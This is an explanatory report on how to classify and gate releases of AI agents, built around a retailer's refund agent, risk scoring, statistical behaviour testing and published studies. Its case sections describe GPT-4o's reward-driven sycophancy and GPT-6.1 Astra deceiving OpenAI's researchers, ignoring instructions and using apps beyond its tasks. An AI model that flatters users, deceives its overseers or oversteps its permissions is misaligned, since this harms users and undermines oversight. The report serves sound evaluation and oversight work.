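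*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a full set of fields for AI agents. "BOM" stands for bill of materials, a list of a product's components. A software bill of materials may show that an agent contains a web browser library, but it doesn't show whether the agent is allowed to send an email without asking anyone. AgentRiskBOM adds this kind of information in ten groups of fields.

| Group | Examples of what it records |
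|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, importance to the business |
| Model | Provider, model, version, where it runs |
| Instructions | Hashes of the text, change control, which inputs the agent may trust |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier |
| Memory and data | Document sources, sensitivity, how long the agent keeps data |
| Orchestration | Maximum number of steps, access to code, browser and network |
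| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, approval rules, emergency stop |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, which agents it trusts |
| Audit | Logs of tool calls, approvals and memory writes |
| Provenance | Origin, date and signature of the record itself |

Dutta and Moharir filled in these fields for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They then made up to three random changes to each record, 33 in all, and ran a program that compared the old and new versions. The possible changes included adding a tool, widening a permission, moving a tool to a higher risk tier, increasing the agent's autonomy, making memory last longer, switching off logging, removing an approval step and replacing the model provider. The program found every change and correctly identified its type.

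This test was easy because the researchers edited a field in a structured file and the program compared the file with the original. The result shows that the fields are specific enough for a mechanical comparison, but not that the program would find a change nobody had entered in the file. The paper reports no rate of false alarms. None of the listed types of change was a tightening, such as an added approval step or a removed permission, so the experiment provides no evidence about how a gate should rate tightening changes.

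### Finding the direction of a change

The direction is obvious when the retailer changes a single number, but a set of access rules can be harder to judge. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has released a free tool that compares rules written in its policy language, Cedar. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four possible results:

- **Equivalent:** both sets of rules allow exactly the same requests.
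- **More permissive:** the new rules allow everything the old ones did, and more.
- **Less permissive:** the new rules allow only part of what the old ones did.
- **Incomparable:** each set allows some requests that the other refuses.

The tool translates both sets of rules into mathematical formulas. A solver then searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies. The solver covers every possible request, while ordinary tests check only a sample.

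AWS illustrates this with a photo-sharing application. A developer splits one long rule into three shorter ones to make it easier to read, intending no change in meaning. The tool reports that the new rules are less permissive. One of them blocks access to private photos without an exception for the owner, so people can no longer see their own.

Small slips like this are easy to make. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement for its example refund tool as refunds of "$500 or less," but the sample rule permits only amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

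If the retailer wrote its refund limit as a Cedar rule, the tool would label (d), the increase to $500, more permissive and (e), the cut to $20, less permissive. If the retailer instead set a limit of $500 for customers who joined more than a year ago and $50 for everyone else, the tool would label the change incomparable with the old limit of $100. The retailer should rate the loosening and the tightening separately, because a lower limit for new customers doesn't prevent a mistaken $300 refund to a longer-standing one.

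The tool compares only access rules, not models or instructions, so the retailer has to mark the reworded greeting (a) and the new model version (b) as unclear. Switching off a log is also unclear because it doesn't give the agent more power or change how often it asks a human.

### Rating the harm

If a change loosens the agent's limits, the retailer looks for what the agent could do wrong with its new freedom. If a change tightens them, the retailer looks for what customers or staff would lose if the agent had to wait or refuse. If it is unclear which the change does, the retailer should consider both and base the severity class on the worse harm.

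*Reach* is close to what agent-axiom calls blast radius, the most damage a change could do if the team is wrong about it. *Reversibility* depends largely on the agent's tools. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for financial institutions, separates tools that only read data from tools that write it. It divides the tools that write data into reversible ones, such as document drafting, and irreversible ones, such as wire transfers.

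The *time before anyone notices* matters because an agent can repeat a mistake many times. If the retailer's agent wrongly grants five $400 refunds a day, the retailer loses $2,000 if staff notice after one day and $60,000 if they notice after 30.

The retailer could combine the three ratings with a simple rule. It starts with reach:

- **Low:** a mistake produces an odd sentence or costs one customer a little time.
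- **Medium:** a mistake affects one customer's money or records, or delays many customers.
- **High:** a single action can affect the money or records of many customers.

It then raises the rating by one level if it could not undo the harm without outside help, and by another if staff would probably not notice the harm within a day, up to a maximum of High.

| Change | Direction | Reach | Could the retailer undo the harm alone? | Would staff notice within a day? | Class |
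|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Reworded greeting | Unclear | Low: odd wording | Yes | Yes | Low, if tests find no other effect |
| (b) New model version | Unclear | Medium: wrong refunds of up to $100 | No | Perhaps not | High |
| (c) Tool for editing records | Loosening | Medium: errors in a customer's record | Yes, if the tool saves the old values | No | High |
| (d) Limit raised to $500 | Loosening | Medium: wrong refunds of up to $500 | No | Perhaps not | High |
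| (e) Limit lowered to $20 | Tightening | Medium: many customers wait | Yes | Yes | Medium |

The new model and the higher limit are both in the high class because the retailer can't recover a mistaken refund without the customer's cooperation. The record-editing tool is also in the high class because, although the retailer could restore an old address, a wrong one might go unnoticed until a parcel went missing. If an employee checked a list of edits every day, the tool would move down to the medium class. A team can therefore get a lighter review by making its change safer.

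The lower limit tightens the configuration, but it isn't harmless. Suppose 300 refunds a day fall between $20 and $100, and an employee needs two minutes for each. The change then adds ten hours of work a day. Staff would see the queue growing on the first day, and the retailer could restore the old limit and pay the delayed refunds, so the rating stays at medium.

If the retailer released all five changes together, the release would be in the high class, because a release takes the class of its most severe change. Averaging the classes would give the wrong result, because adding harmless edits would lower the rating of a release that contains a dangerous one. The new greeting would have to wait for the approvals that the new model needs, so the team would do better to release the greeting separately.

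### Should every change to a guardrail be in the top class?

The published schemes disagree most about changes to an agent's guardrails, the limits and filters that restrict what it may do. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers minor changes of wording, adjustments to logging and similar edits that can't materially alter the agent's behavior. These need only automated tests.
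- **Tier 2** covers new tools, restructured instructions and changes to model settings. These also need a colleague's review.
- **Tier 3** covers increases in autonomy, new categories of tool, new models and any modification to a guardrail. These need automated tests and the approval of several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

Under these tiers, the greeting would be in Tier 1, and the new model and the $500 limit would be in Tier 3. The record-editing tool would be in Tier 3 if the retailer considered it a new category of tool, and in Tier 2 otherwise. The $20 limit is harder to place. It modifies a guardrail, which puts it in Tier 3, but it reduces the agent's autonomy, and AWS lists only increases in autonomy.

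agent-axiom puts policy relaxations in its high-risk class, along with new powers to write data and expansions of autonomy or memory. It does not list policy tightenings in any class. However, its sample program for assigning classes ignores direction. The program rates any policy change as medium-risk unless the change also affects write access or outside connections. It would give the $500 limit and the $20 limit the same class, and it would rate the $500 limit lower than agent-axiom's own list does.

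Under AWS's approach, nobody can get a lighter review by describing a loosening as a tightening, whether by mistake or on purpose. But the approach can delay urgent changes. If the retailer discovers on a Saturday that fraudsters are exploiting the agent, it must find a technical lead and a business owner before it can lower the limit. A scheme that reserves the top class for loosenings avoids this delay, but it depends on correctly distinguishing them from tightenings.

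A mechanical comparison can show whether a change to a refund limit or an access rule tightens or relaxes it, so the retailer has little reason to put every tightening in the top class. But nobody can be sure from the text alone whether a reworded safety instruction is stricter, so that kind of change belongs in the top class with the relaxations.

AWS and agent-axiom both put routine logging changes in the lowest class. That makes sense for renaming a log but not for switching one off, which Dutta and Moharir included among the risky changes in their experiment. Without a log of refunds, staff would take longer to discover wrong payments. Under the rule above, switching it off would be in the high class, even though the agent's behavior would not change.

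A small edit can also have a large effect on the business. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends classifying each change by both its technical scope and its business impact. Replacing "30 days" with "90 days" in the agent's instructions changes only one number, but it triples the time every customer has to claim a refund. Under this scheme, the change would need approval from whoever is responsible for refund policy.

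### Scores for whole agents

Some schemes calculate a risk score for the whole agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj use the formula

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is the worst harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10, and A is its autonomy, from 1 to 5. T adds up weights for the agent's tools, from 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data to 5 for an irreversible one, and cannot exceed 20. An agent with a score of 28.5 or more is in the top tier, and one below 15.2 is in the lowest.

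The cap on T keeps an agent from scoring high only because it has many tools. One agent in the paper has 60 tools, all of which can only read internal data. Adding the tool weights directly to I × A would give it 32 points and put it near the top tier, but the capped formula gives it 9.2 and keeps it in the lowest tier.

The formula is less useful for classifying changes. A new tool for irreversible wire transfers adds at most 5 to T, which adds at most 2 points to R, unless somebody also raises the rating for harm. An agent with 20 points would stay in the middle tier after getting this tool. The autonomy scale is also too coarse to reflect a change in the refund limit. Level 4 describes an agent that handles routine cases without review and refers exceptions to a human, which fits the retailer's agent whether its limit is $20, $100 or $500.

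AgentRiskBOM's score has a different weakness, because changing the weights of its factors can change an agent's label. The score combines the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, how long its memory lasts, and gaps in oversight such as missing logs. Dutta and Moharir compared it with a second formula that used different weights. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73, where 1 means they ranked the agents in the same order and 0 means the orders were unrelated. But when each formula sorted the agents into five labeled bands, such as Moderate and High, the labels agreed for only six of the 13 agents (46%).

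The formulas thus rank agents by risk in a fairly similar order, but they don't agree as well on which ones are high-risk. A rough order is enough for a security team deciding what to review first, but a release gate needs the label, because the label determines which tests and signatures a change requires. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score for sorting and say that human reviewers should help calibrate the boundaries. Even perfect agreement would not show that either formula predicts harm, since the researchers didn't compare the scores with actual incidents.

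### Learning risk from past incidents

A company with enough past incidents can use them to train a model that estimates the risk of each new change. Meta does this for code changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tests several versions of Meta's "diff risk score," which estimates how likely a code change is to cause a severe incident affecting users. Meta can then hold the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes for extra attention.

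The researchers trained the models on 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused severe incidents. They tested the models on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents.

| Share of changes held | Incidents caught by random selection | Incidents caught by a simple statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
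| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The statistical model used about a dozen facts about each change, including how many files it touched, whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents, and how experienced the author was. The language model read the title, the author's test plan and the code. It had already been trained on Meta's earlier code changes, and the researchers then trained it to recognize risky ones. Without that second round of training, it caught only 12.1% of incidents at the 5% level, fewer than the statistical model did.

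Both models did much better than chance, but most of the changes they selected were harmless. At the 5% level, Meta would hold about 9,050 changes to catch 80 incidents, or 113 changes for each incident. At 50%, it would hold about 90,500 to catch 270, or 335 for each. A score with so many false alarms can justify reviewing a change again but not rejecting it outright. Meta used the 5% level at weekends, when few engineers are available to fix problems, and the 50% level in periods of heavy use such as Black Friday.

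These figures come from historical data at one company, and the system has changed since. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% as an example of what the score aims for, not as a test result. The paper also describes fixed rules that Meta combines with the score. For instance, code subject to financial-reporting law cannot skip human review, however low its score. Another rule applies to an AI agent that writes code changes by following stored sets of instructions. Changes from a set can skip review only if that set has caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days. Identical edits from two sets can therefore be treated differently if one set has caused a recent incident.

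Kurup, Vyas and colleagues at Amazon's Prime Video trained a model on 2,980 code changes, 149 of which had caused incidents (*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, 2026). It caught about 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were correct. Its accuracy was much higher than that of Meta's model partly because 5% of these changes had caused incidents, compared with 0.17% in Meta's test. Unlike Meta, the researchers did not reserve the latest changes for testing, so their results are weaker evidence of how well the model would predict future incidents.

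The Prime Video study also found that the size of a change was a poor predictor. A model that used only measures of size, such as the number of lines added, did much worse than one that used only the structure and complexity of the code. Removing the measures of size from the full model made almost no difference. A gate that sent every long edit to senior reviewers and let short ones through would have relied on weak evidence.

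Kurup and colleagues also asked a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the changes after seeing six examples. It caught 78% of the risky ones, nearly as many as the trained model, but only 16% of its warnings were correct, so relying on it in this test would have sent hundreds of safe changes to reviewers. Newer models may do better.

The retailer can't copy Meta's method, because it doesn't have thousands of past incidents. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) also describes configuration changes as another large cause of severe incidents, after code, but says that Meta's models for predicting their risk are at an earlier stage than those for code. For now, the retailer needs explicit rules. It can still record each change's class and whether the change caused harm. If several changes in the low class caused harm, it would know that its boundaries were wrong.

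### Correcting wrong classes

**Edits to instructions.** Reading a new instruction is not enough to predict its effect. According to Anthropic, an instruction that shortened Claude Code's replies hurt coding quality in combination with other instruction changes, so testing it alone might have missed the problem.

The remedy is to treat the class of any text edit as provisional. The retailer would run its behavior tests on the complete configuration it plans to release and compare the results with the baseline. An edit to the greeting would stay in the low class if it changed only the greeting, but would move to the high class if the agent also began to grant more refunds. The tests also need to match the model in use, since the same sentence may affect two models differently. Anthropic promised broad, model-specific tests for Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude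 Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

**Understated classes.** An author who wants to release a change quickly has a reason to call it minor. Even a score calculated by a program can influence what authors do. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomized trial on 15,794 code changes that Meta's model had rated among the riskiest. For about half of them, Meta assigned an extra reviewer and showed the author a warning before release. In that group, the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher. Some authors may have made their code safer, and others may have only lowered its score. The trial can't distinguish between the two because the researchers measured the score, not the number of incidents.

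The retailer can reduce the problem by having a program assign the class from the recorded differences. A change's author could raise the class but would need a second person's agreement to lower it. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest something similar for the harm rating in their formula, which a business manager assigns and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. The retailer should also have somebody independent reclassify a random sample of low-class changes each month, because an author is less likely to call a new tool a "wording change" if a colleague may check.

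**Split changes.** The rule above gives even an $80 increase in the refund limit a high rating, since a mistaken refund is hard to recover. A retailer might exempt increases of less than $100 to save time, but five $80 increases could then raise the limit from $100 to $500 without a full review.

To prevent this, the gate can compare each proposal with the last fully reviewed configuration as well as the current one. The first step, to $180, would be $80 above the reviewed limit and would pass. The second, to $260, would be $160 above it and would need a full review. This comparison also catches combinations of different changes. Suppose one employee lets the agent read customer records, another later lets it edit them, and a third stops logging the edits. Each might see only a small adjustment, but a comparison with the last reviewed configuration would show all three changes together.

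Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that AgentRiskBOM depends on accurate declarations. A tool recorded as read-only may have a password that also lets it write. A model provider may update a model without telling its customers. In either case, comparing the two records would show no difference.

Part of the remedy is to generate the record from the system itself. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, a program scans the agent's configuration files after every edit and on a regular schedule. It also queries the model provider's system for the version that is running, and a new version changes the agent's status even if nobody at the company has edited anything.

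The retailer can also enforce its limits outside the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that intercepts an agent's requests to its tools and checks each one against Cedar rules before letting it through. The agent may fail to follow a refund limit that appears only in its instructions, but the service can block a $600 refund using the same rule that reviewers compare. This works only for requests that pass through the service, so the retailer must also make sure that the agent has no password that would let it reach the payment system directly.

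## When should failed behaviour block a release?

A severity class determines how much testing a change needs, but not which test results should block its release. That is often easy to decide for ordinary software, because a program that adds two numbers wrongly will do so every time. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an AI agent can handle a request well once and badly the next time. Suppose the retailer gives the new model version (b) the same request 20 times, from a customer who wants a refund for shoes bought at another shop. The agent refuses 19 times and pays the refund once. If the retailer had run the test only once, the agent would probably have passed.

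A behavior gate therefore has to estimate how often the agent fails. The retailer first decides what counts as a failure. (Whether stopping to ask an employee counts is a separate question.) The retailer then chooses how many times to run each test and how many failures block the release.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If the agent passes all 300 runs of a test, its true failure rate may still be above zero. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 runs in a row. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", puts this 95% upper limit at roughly 3/n after n runs without a failure.

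Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the harm and the number of requests. An agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day would make ten mistakes daily at that rate. The retailer could accept ten clumsy sentences, but not ten customers seeing somebody else's address. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 requests, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean runs. With 300 runs, it would have only a 3% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests.

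Rare failures matter more as the number of users grows. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had sent one message a week, a failure that occurred once in 10,000 messages would have happened 50,000 times a week.

Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare, serious failures. The retailer can do better by having testers try to trick the agent into revealing an address. Their success rate won't show how often the failure would occur with ordinary customers, but one success proves it can happen. A limit enforced outside the agent and a staged rollout give some protection against the failures testers miss.

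The 1% figure also applies only to requests like those in the test. Running one question 300 times provides good evidence about that question but very little about the different questions other customers will ask.

### How large a drop can a test detect?

When the retailer replaces a model, it also wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. If the old version passes 95% of the time and the new one 92%, that three-point drop means 30 more failures a day at 1,000 requests a day. A drop of roughly that size on one test led Anthropic to remove its word limits from Claude Code.

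Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing AI agents, gives a standard formula for the number of runs each version needs:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 832

The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate, the chance of wrongly flagging an equally good version, at 5%. The 0.842 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real drop of this size, at 80%. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two pass rates, and 0.03 is the drop. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, small drops need much larger samples to detect.

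| Fall in pass rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | About 110 |
| 95% to 90% | About 340 |
| 95% to 92% | About 830 |
| 95% to 94% | About 6,400 |

With 100 runs per version, the test would detect the fall from 95% to 92% only about one time in five. "No significant difference" in such a test is weak evidence that the new version is as good as the old one.

The cost of comparing two versions depends on the task. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 832 runs of each version would cost about $8,300 to $25,000. His own experiments used much simpler tasks and cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each. At that price, the same comparison would cost about $50.

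The retailer can halve the cost by reusing the old version's results and testing only the new version, if the test stays the same. OpenAI (2026) changed some of its alignment tests in September and then published results for its existing model, GPT-6 Astra, on the new versions. That month it also corrected some of the model's health scores because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. In both cases the old scores were no longer a fair baseline.

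**False alarms** become more likely as a gate uses more tests. If the retailer runs 50 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a version exactly as good as the old one has a 92% chance of failing at least one. A gate that blocked on any failure would stop nearly every release, including those that fix safety problems.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni method, a standard correction that requires the most striking of 50 results to have less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. This makes real drops harder to detect. To detect the fall from 95% to 92% at that level, the retailer would need about 2,080 runs per version instead of 832. It may be better off with fewer tests, each covering a failure that would justify stopping a release.

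Engineers often rerun noisy tests, which is reasonable if they combine the results. If they instead rerun a failed test up to twice and keep the best result, a test that catches a bad version 80% of the time would catch it only 51% of the time, because the version would have to fail all three runs.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

AgentAssay adds a third verdict, inconclusive, for when the evidence is too weak to pass or fail an agent. Suppose an agent must pass at least 85% of the time and it passes 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true pass rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 79% to 96%. The true rate could be on either side of 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the agent passes 180 of 200 runs, the observed rate is still 90%, but the bottom of the interval is just above 85%, so the verdict is pass. The verdict is fail only if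 the whole interval lies below 85%.

The gate releases a version that passes its tests and blocks one that fails. One failed test fails the whole set. The gate holds a version for manual review if the verdict is inconclusive or the tests cover too little of the agent, for instance because no test uses one of its tools.

When comparing two versions, Bhardwaj counts a result as a "fail" only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team chooses. The minimum is meant to keep trivial differences from stopping a release, but it also makes the test less likely to catch a real drop. If the true drop and the minimum are both three points, the observed drop will fall short of the minimum about half the time, however many runs the team does. With 832 runs per version, the gate would block this release about 50% of the time, send it to manual review 30%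 of the time and pass it 20% of the time. The detection rate stated in the paper is therefore higher than its rule can achieve. A team that wants to catch a three-point drop should set the minimum at about two.

Bhardwaj tested the framework on five models in three settings: online shopping, customer support and writing code. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needed an average of 22 runs, compared with 100 for a fixed test. However, the agents in this comparison passed every run, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. Also, 22 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 13%.

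He also tested a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 measurements, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. This method detected changes in behavior 86% of the time according to the paper's main results table, but 79% according to the text elsewhere. Neither figure shows that it can detect harm, because he had not deliberately broken any of the agents, and experiments that do so were still in preparation. A new model that solved the same problems in fewer steps would also change the fingerprint, so a changed fingerprint justifies a warning or a closer look but not a block.

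### Cases that flip from pass to fail

An overall pass rate can hide changes that matter to customers. If a new version fixes 50 cases and breaks 50 others, its pass rate stays the same, but 50 kinds of request that used to work no longer do.

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a release process built around cases that flip between passing and failing. The process runs the current agent on a fixed set of cases and records each step. A language model that can't see the agent's instructions or code then describes what went wrong, and scripts count the most common problems. The process uses these results to produce one candidate version, runs it on the same cases, and counts the flips in each direction. It then promotes or discards the candidate.

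On StableToolBench, a benchmark for using software tools, the process produced 11 candidates and rejected three. These five show how it decided:

| Candidate | Fixed cases | Newly failing cases | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | Accepted |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | Rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | Rejected |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | Rejected |

Candidate 3 fixed more cases than any other and would have raised the pass rate, but the gate rejected it because it broke 28 cases, or 4% of those that had worked. Its fixes also matched its intended problems less well than those of the accepted candidates. The gate did allow some new failures. It accepted candidate 2, which broke more cases than candidate 11, because candidate 2 fixed 30. Zhang sets no universal limit and leaves the trade-off to each team.

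Randomness makes flips between pass and fail harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 cases each pass 95% of the time, and the retailer runs the same version twice. About 48 cases will pass the first time and fail the second, and about as many will do the reverse. A rule that blocked any release with 28 new failures would be useless here because it would usually block even an unchanged version. On StableToolBench, the accepted candidates had only two to five new failures each, so random flips were evidently uncommon and 28 new failures were far too many to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain the difference between candidate 11's two fixes and three new failures.

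The retailer can separate real regressions from noise in two ways. It can rerun each flipped case, perhaps 20 times on each version, and leave out the original result because that result was the reason for choosing the case. It can also compare the number of flips in each direction. If 40 cases newly fail and 10 newly pass, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because a split at least that bad would occur only about once in 84,000 tries if flips in both directions were equally likely. The overall fall is again three percentage points in 1,000 cases, but running both versions on the same cases gives stronger evidence than using two separate samples would.

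Zhang also ran the process without the gate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The share of working cases that broke rose from 3.1% to 14.8%, and the number of "bad releases," promoted versions that broke more cases than a preset limit allowed, rose from zero to four. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the gate had selected versions by their performance on the same cases used to count the breakages. On tasks kept separate until the end, the agent scored 34.2% with the gate and 35.0% without it. That gap is too small to mean much, since the paper elsewhere reports 35.5% for the full process on the same benchmark. The gate did what it was designed to do, but the experiment doesn't show that users would meet fewer regressions on new tasks.

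### Limits that a good average cannot offset

Most agents have several qualities worth measuring, and a team must decide whether a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate that does not allow this. It served a marketing assistant, built from eight cooperating agents, that was still in internal testing. The gate applied five separate thresholds:

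- at least 80% of test cases succeed;
- the assistant keeps track of earlier conversation in at least 90% of research tasks that need it;
- 95% of answers arrive within 15 seconds;
- at least 95% of safety tests pass;
- at least 80% of answers that need a source cite one.

The gate promotes a version that meets all five targets. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the gate rejects the version, which the paper calls a rollback. The gate holds any other version while engineers investigate.

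Over four weeks the team ran the gate 38 times while the set of test questions grew from 59 to 133. The gate promoted 36 versions, held none and rolled back two. In the two it rolled back, only 50% of the answers that needed a source cited one. Both still succeeded on 100% of test cases, kept track of every conversation and passed 97% of safety tests. These four scores average about 87%, so a gate that required only an 80% average would have promoted both versions.

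The evidence for the gate as a whole is still thin. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs and had the same cause. No version was held, so there is no evidence of how well the engineers' investigations would have worked. The lowest success rate in any run was 91.5%, above the 80% threshold. The gate used fixed thresholds and did not compare each version with the last, so a version whose success rate fell from 98% to 81% would have passed.

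Maiorano also had two people judge 60 test cases without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with each other in 83% of cases but with the gate in only 67% and 63%, and the second person's agreement with the gate was no better than chance. This was partly because 16 of the 20 cases the gate had failed were only slow, which the judges could not see from the text. But a language model acting as a third judge rejected nine of the 40 answers the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and cut-off replies. A team can therefore set a careful threshold for success and still count faulty answers towards it.

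The safety threshold is lenient. Because 70% of 95% is 66.5%, a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would have been held for discussion instead of rejected. Most promoted versions failed 2% to 4% of them. That may be tolerable if the failures are slightly impolite refusals, but not if they include giving a stranger a password, and a single percentage doesn't show which kind occurred.

The retailer should therefore first list the failures that good results elsewhere can't offset, such as revealing another customer's data, paying more than the refund limit without an employee's approval, or telling a customer that a refund has been sent when it hasn't. One confirmed case in testing is enough to block the release. No statistical test is necessary, because the question is whether the new version ever fails in these ways.

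Gains on one of the other measures can offset losses on another. The retailer might accept replies that take a second longer if two more customers in every hundred get the right answer, or a slightly colder tone if the agent costs half as much to run. It can still set a minimum standard for each measure, since a reply that takes a minute is too slow however accurate it is. For wrong refunds within the limit, a threshold tested over enough runs makes more sense than a ban, because a few are a normal business cost and many are not.

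An absolute limit is hard to apply when the current version breaks it too. Suppose the new model reveals an address in two of 3,000 test runs and the current model does so in 20. Blocking the release would leave customers with the worse model. The retailer shouldn't ignore its limit for that reason, but it should also treat the finding as a problem with the live system. For example, it could immediately remove the agent's access to addresses and then release the new model without that access.

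### GPT-4o: good scores against testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the evidence the company had before the release.

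Most of the evidence before release was favorable. The standard tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

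The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call."

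More runs would not have helped, because the numbers measured the wrong thing. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied partly on such ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both, so the A/B test did not independently confirm the training result. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on user ratings.

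The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The system message may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behavior.

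The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI edited the model's instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

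If any tester's unease could block a release, many harmless changes of tone would never go out. A hold is a better response to unease. In the GPT-4o case, the company could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, turned them into tests and run both versions of the model on those tests. That might have taken a few days, and the update was not urgent.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model withheld

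On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company said the model had fallen slightly short of its safety standard. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes the decision as OpenAI's own.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a report by *The Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

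As with GPT-4o, there was evidence that the product had improved and evidence that it behaved badly. This time the evidence of bad behavior came from OpenAI's own tests and concerned deception, one of the problems the company had promised in 2025 to treat as a reason to block a release. The improvement also made the bad behavior more dangerous, because when a model works for hours without supervision, nobody is there to notice that it has opened an application it had no permission to use.

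By contrast, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, on September 3, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Safeguards can limit what users get from a model with a dangerous skill. They are less reassuring for a model that ignores instructions and deceives its testers, because its good test results may be misleading too.

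The decision doesn't prove that OpenAI acted because of its 2025 promise, or that it would withhold a model with subtler faults. To judge whether the decision was right, an outsider would need to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved, in what kinds of task, and how often GPT-6 Astra did the same. The last figure matters because GPT-6 Astra stayed in use.

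## Should a stricter approval requirement block a release as failed behaviour does?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did things the company did not want. The retailer's change (e), which cuts the refund limit from $100 to $20, can also make tests fail, but in this case the agent is following the retailer's instructions when it stops to ask an employee about a $60 refund. People use "stricter approval" for three situations, and whether a gate should treat the two failures alike depends partly on which one applies.

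### Three meanings of stricter approval

Change (e) makes the new version ask humans more often at run time. People who oppose blocking would give the change a warning, so the gate would let it through but record how many more claims will go to employees. People who favor blocking would reject the change if it fails existing tests, or at least hold it until its author has shown that the staff can handle the extra claims.

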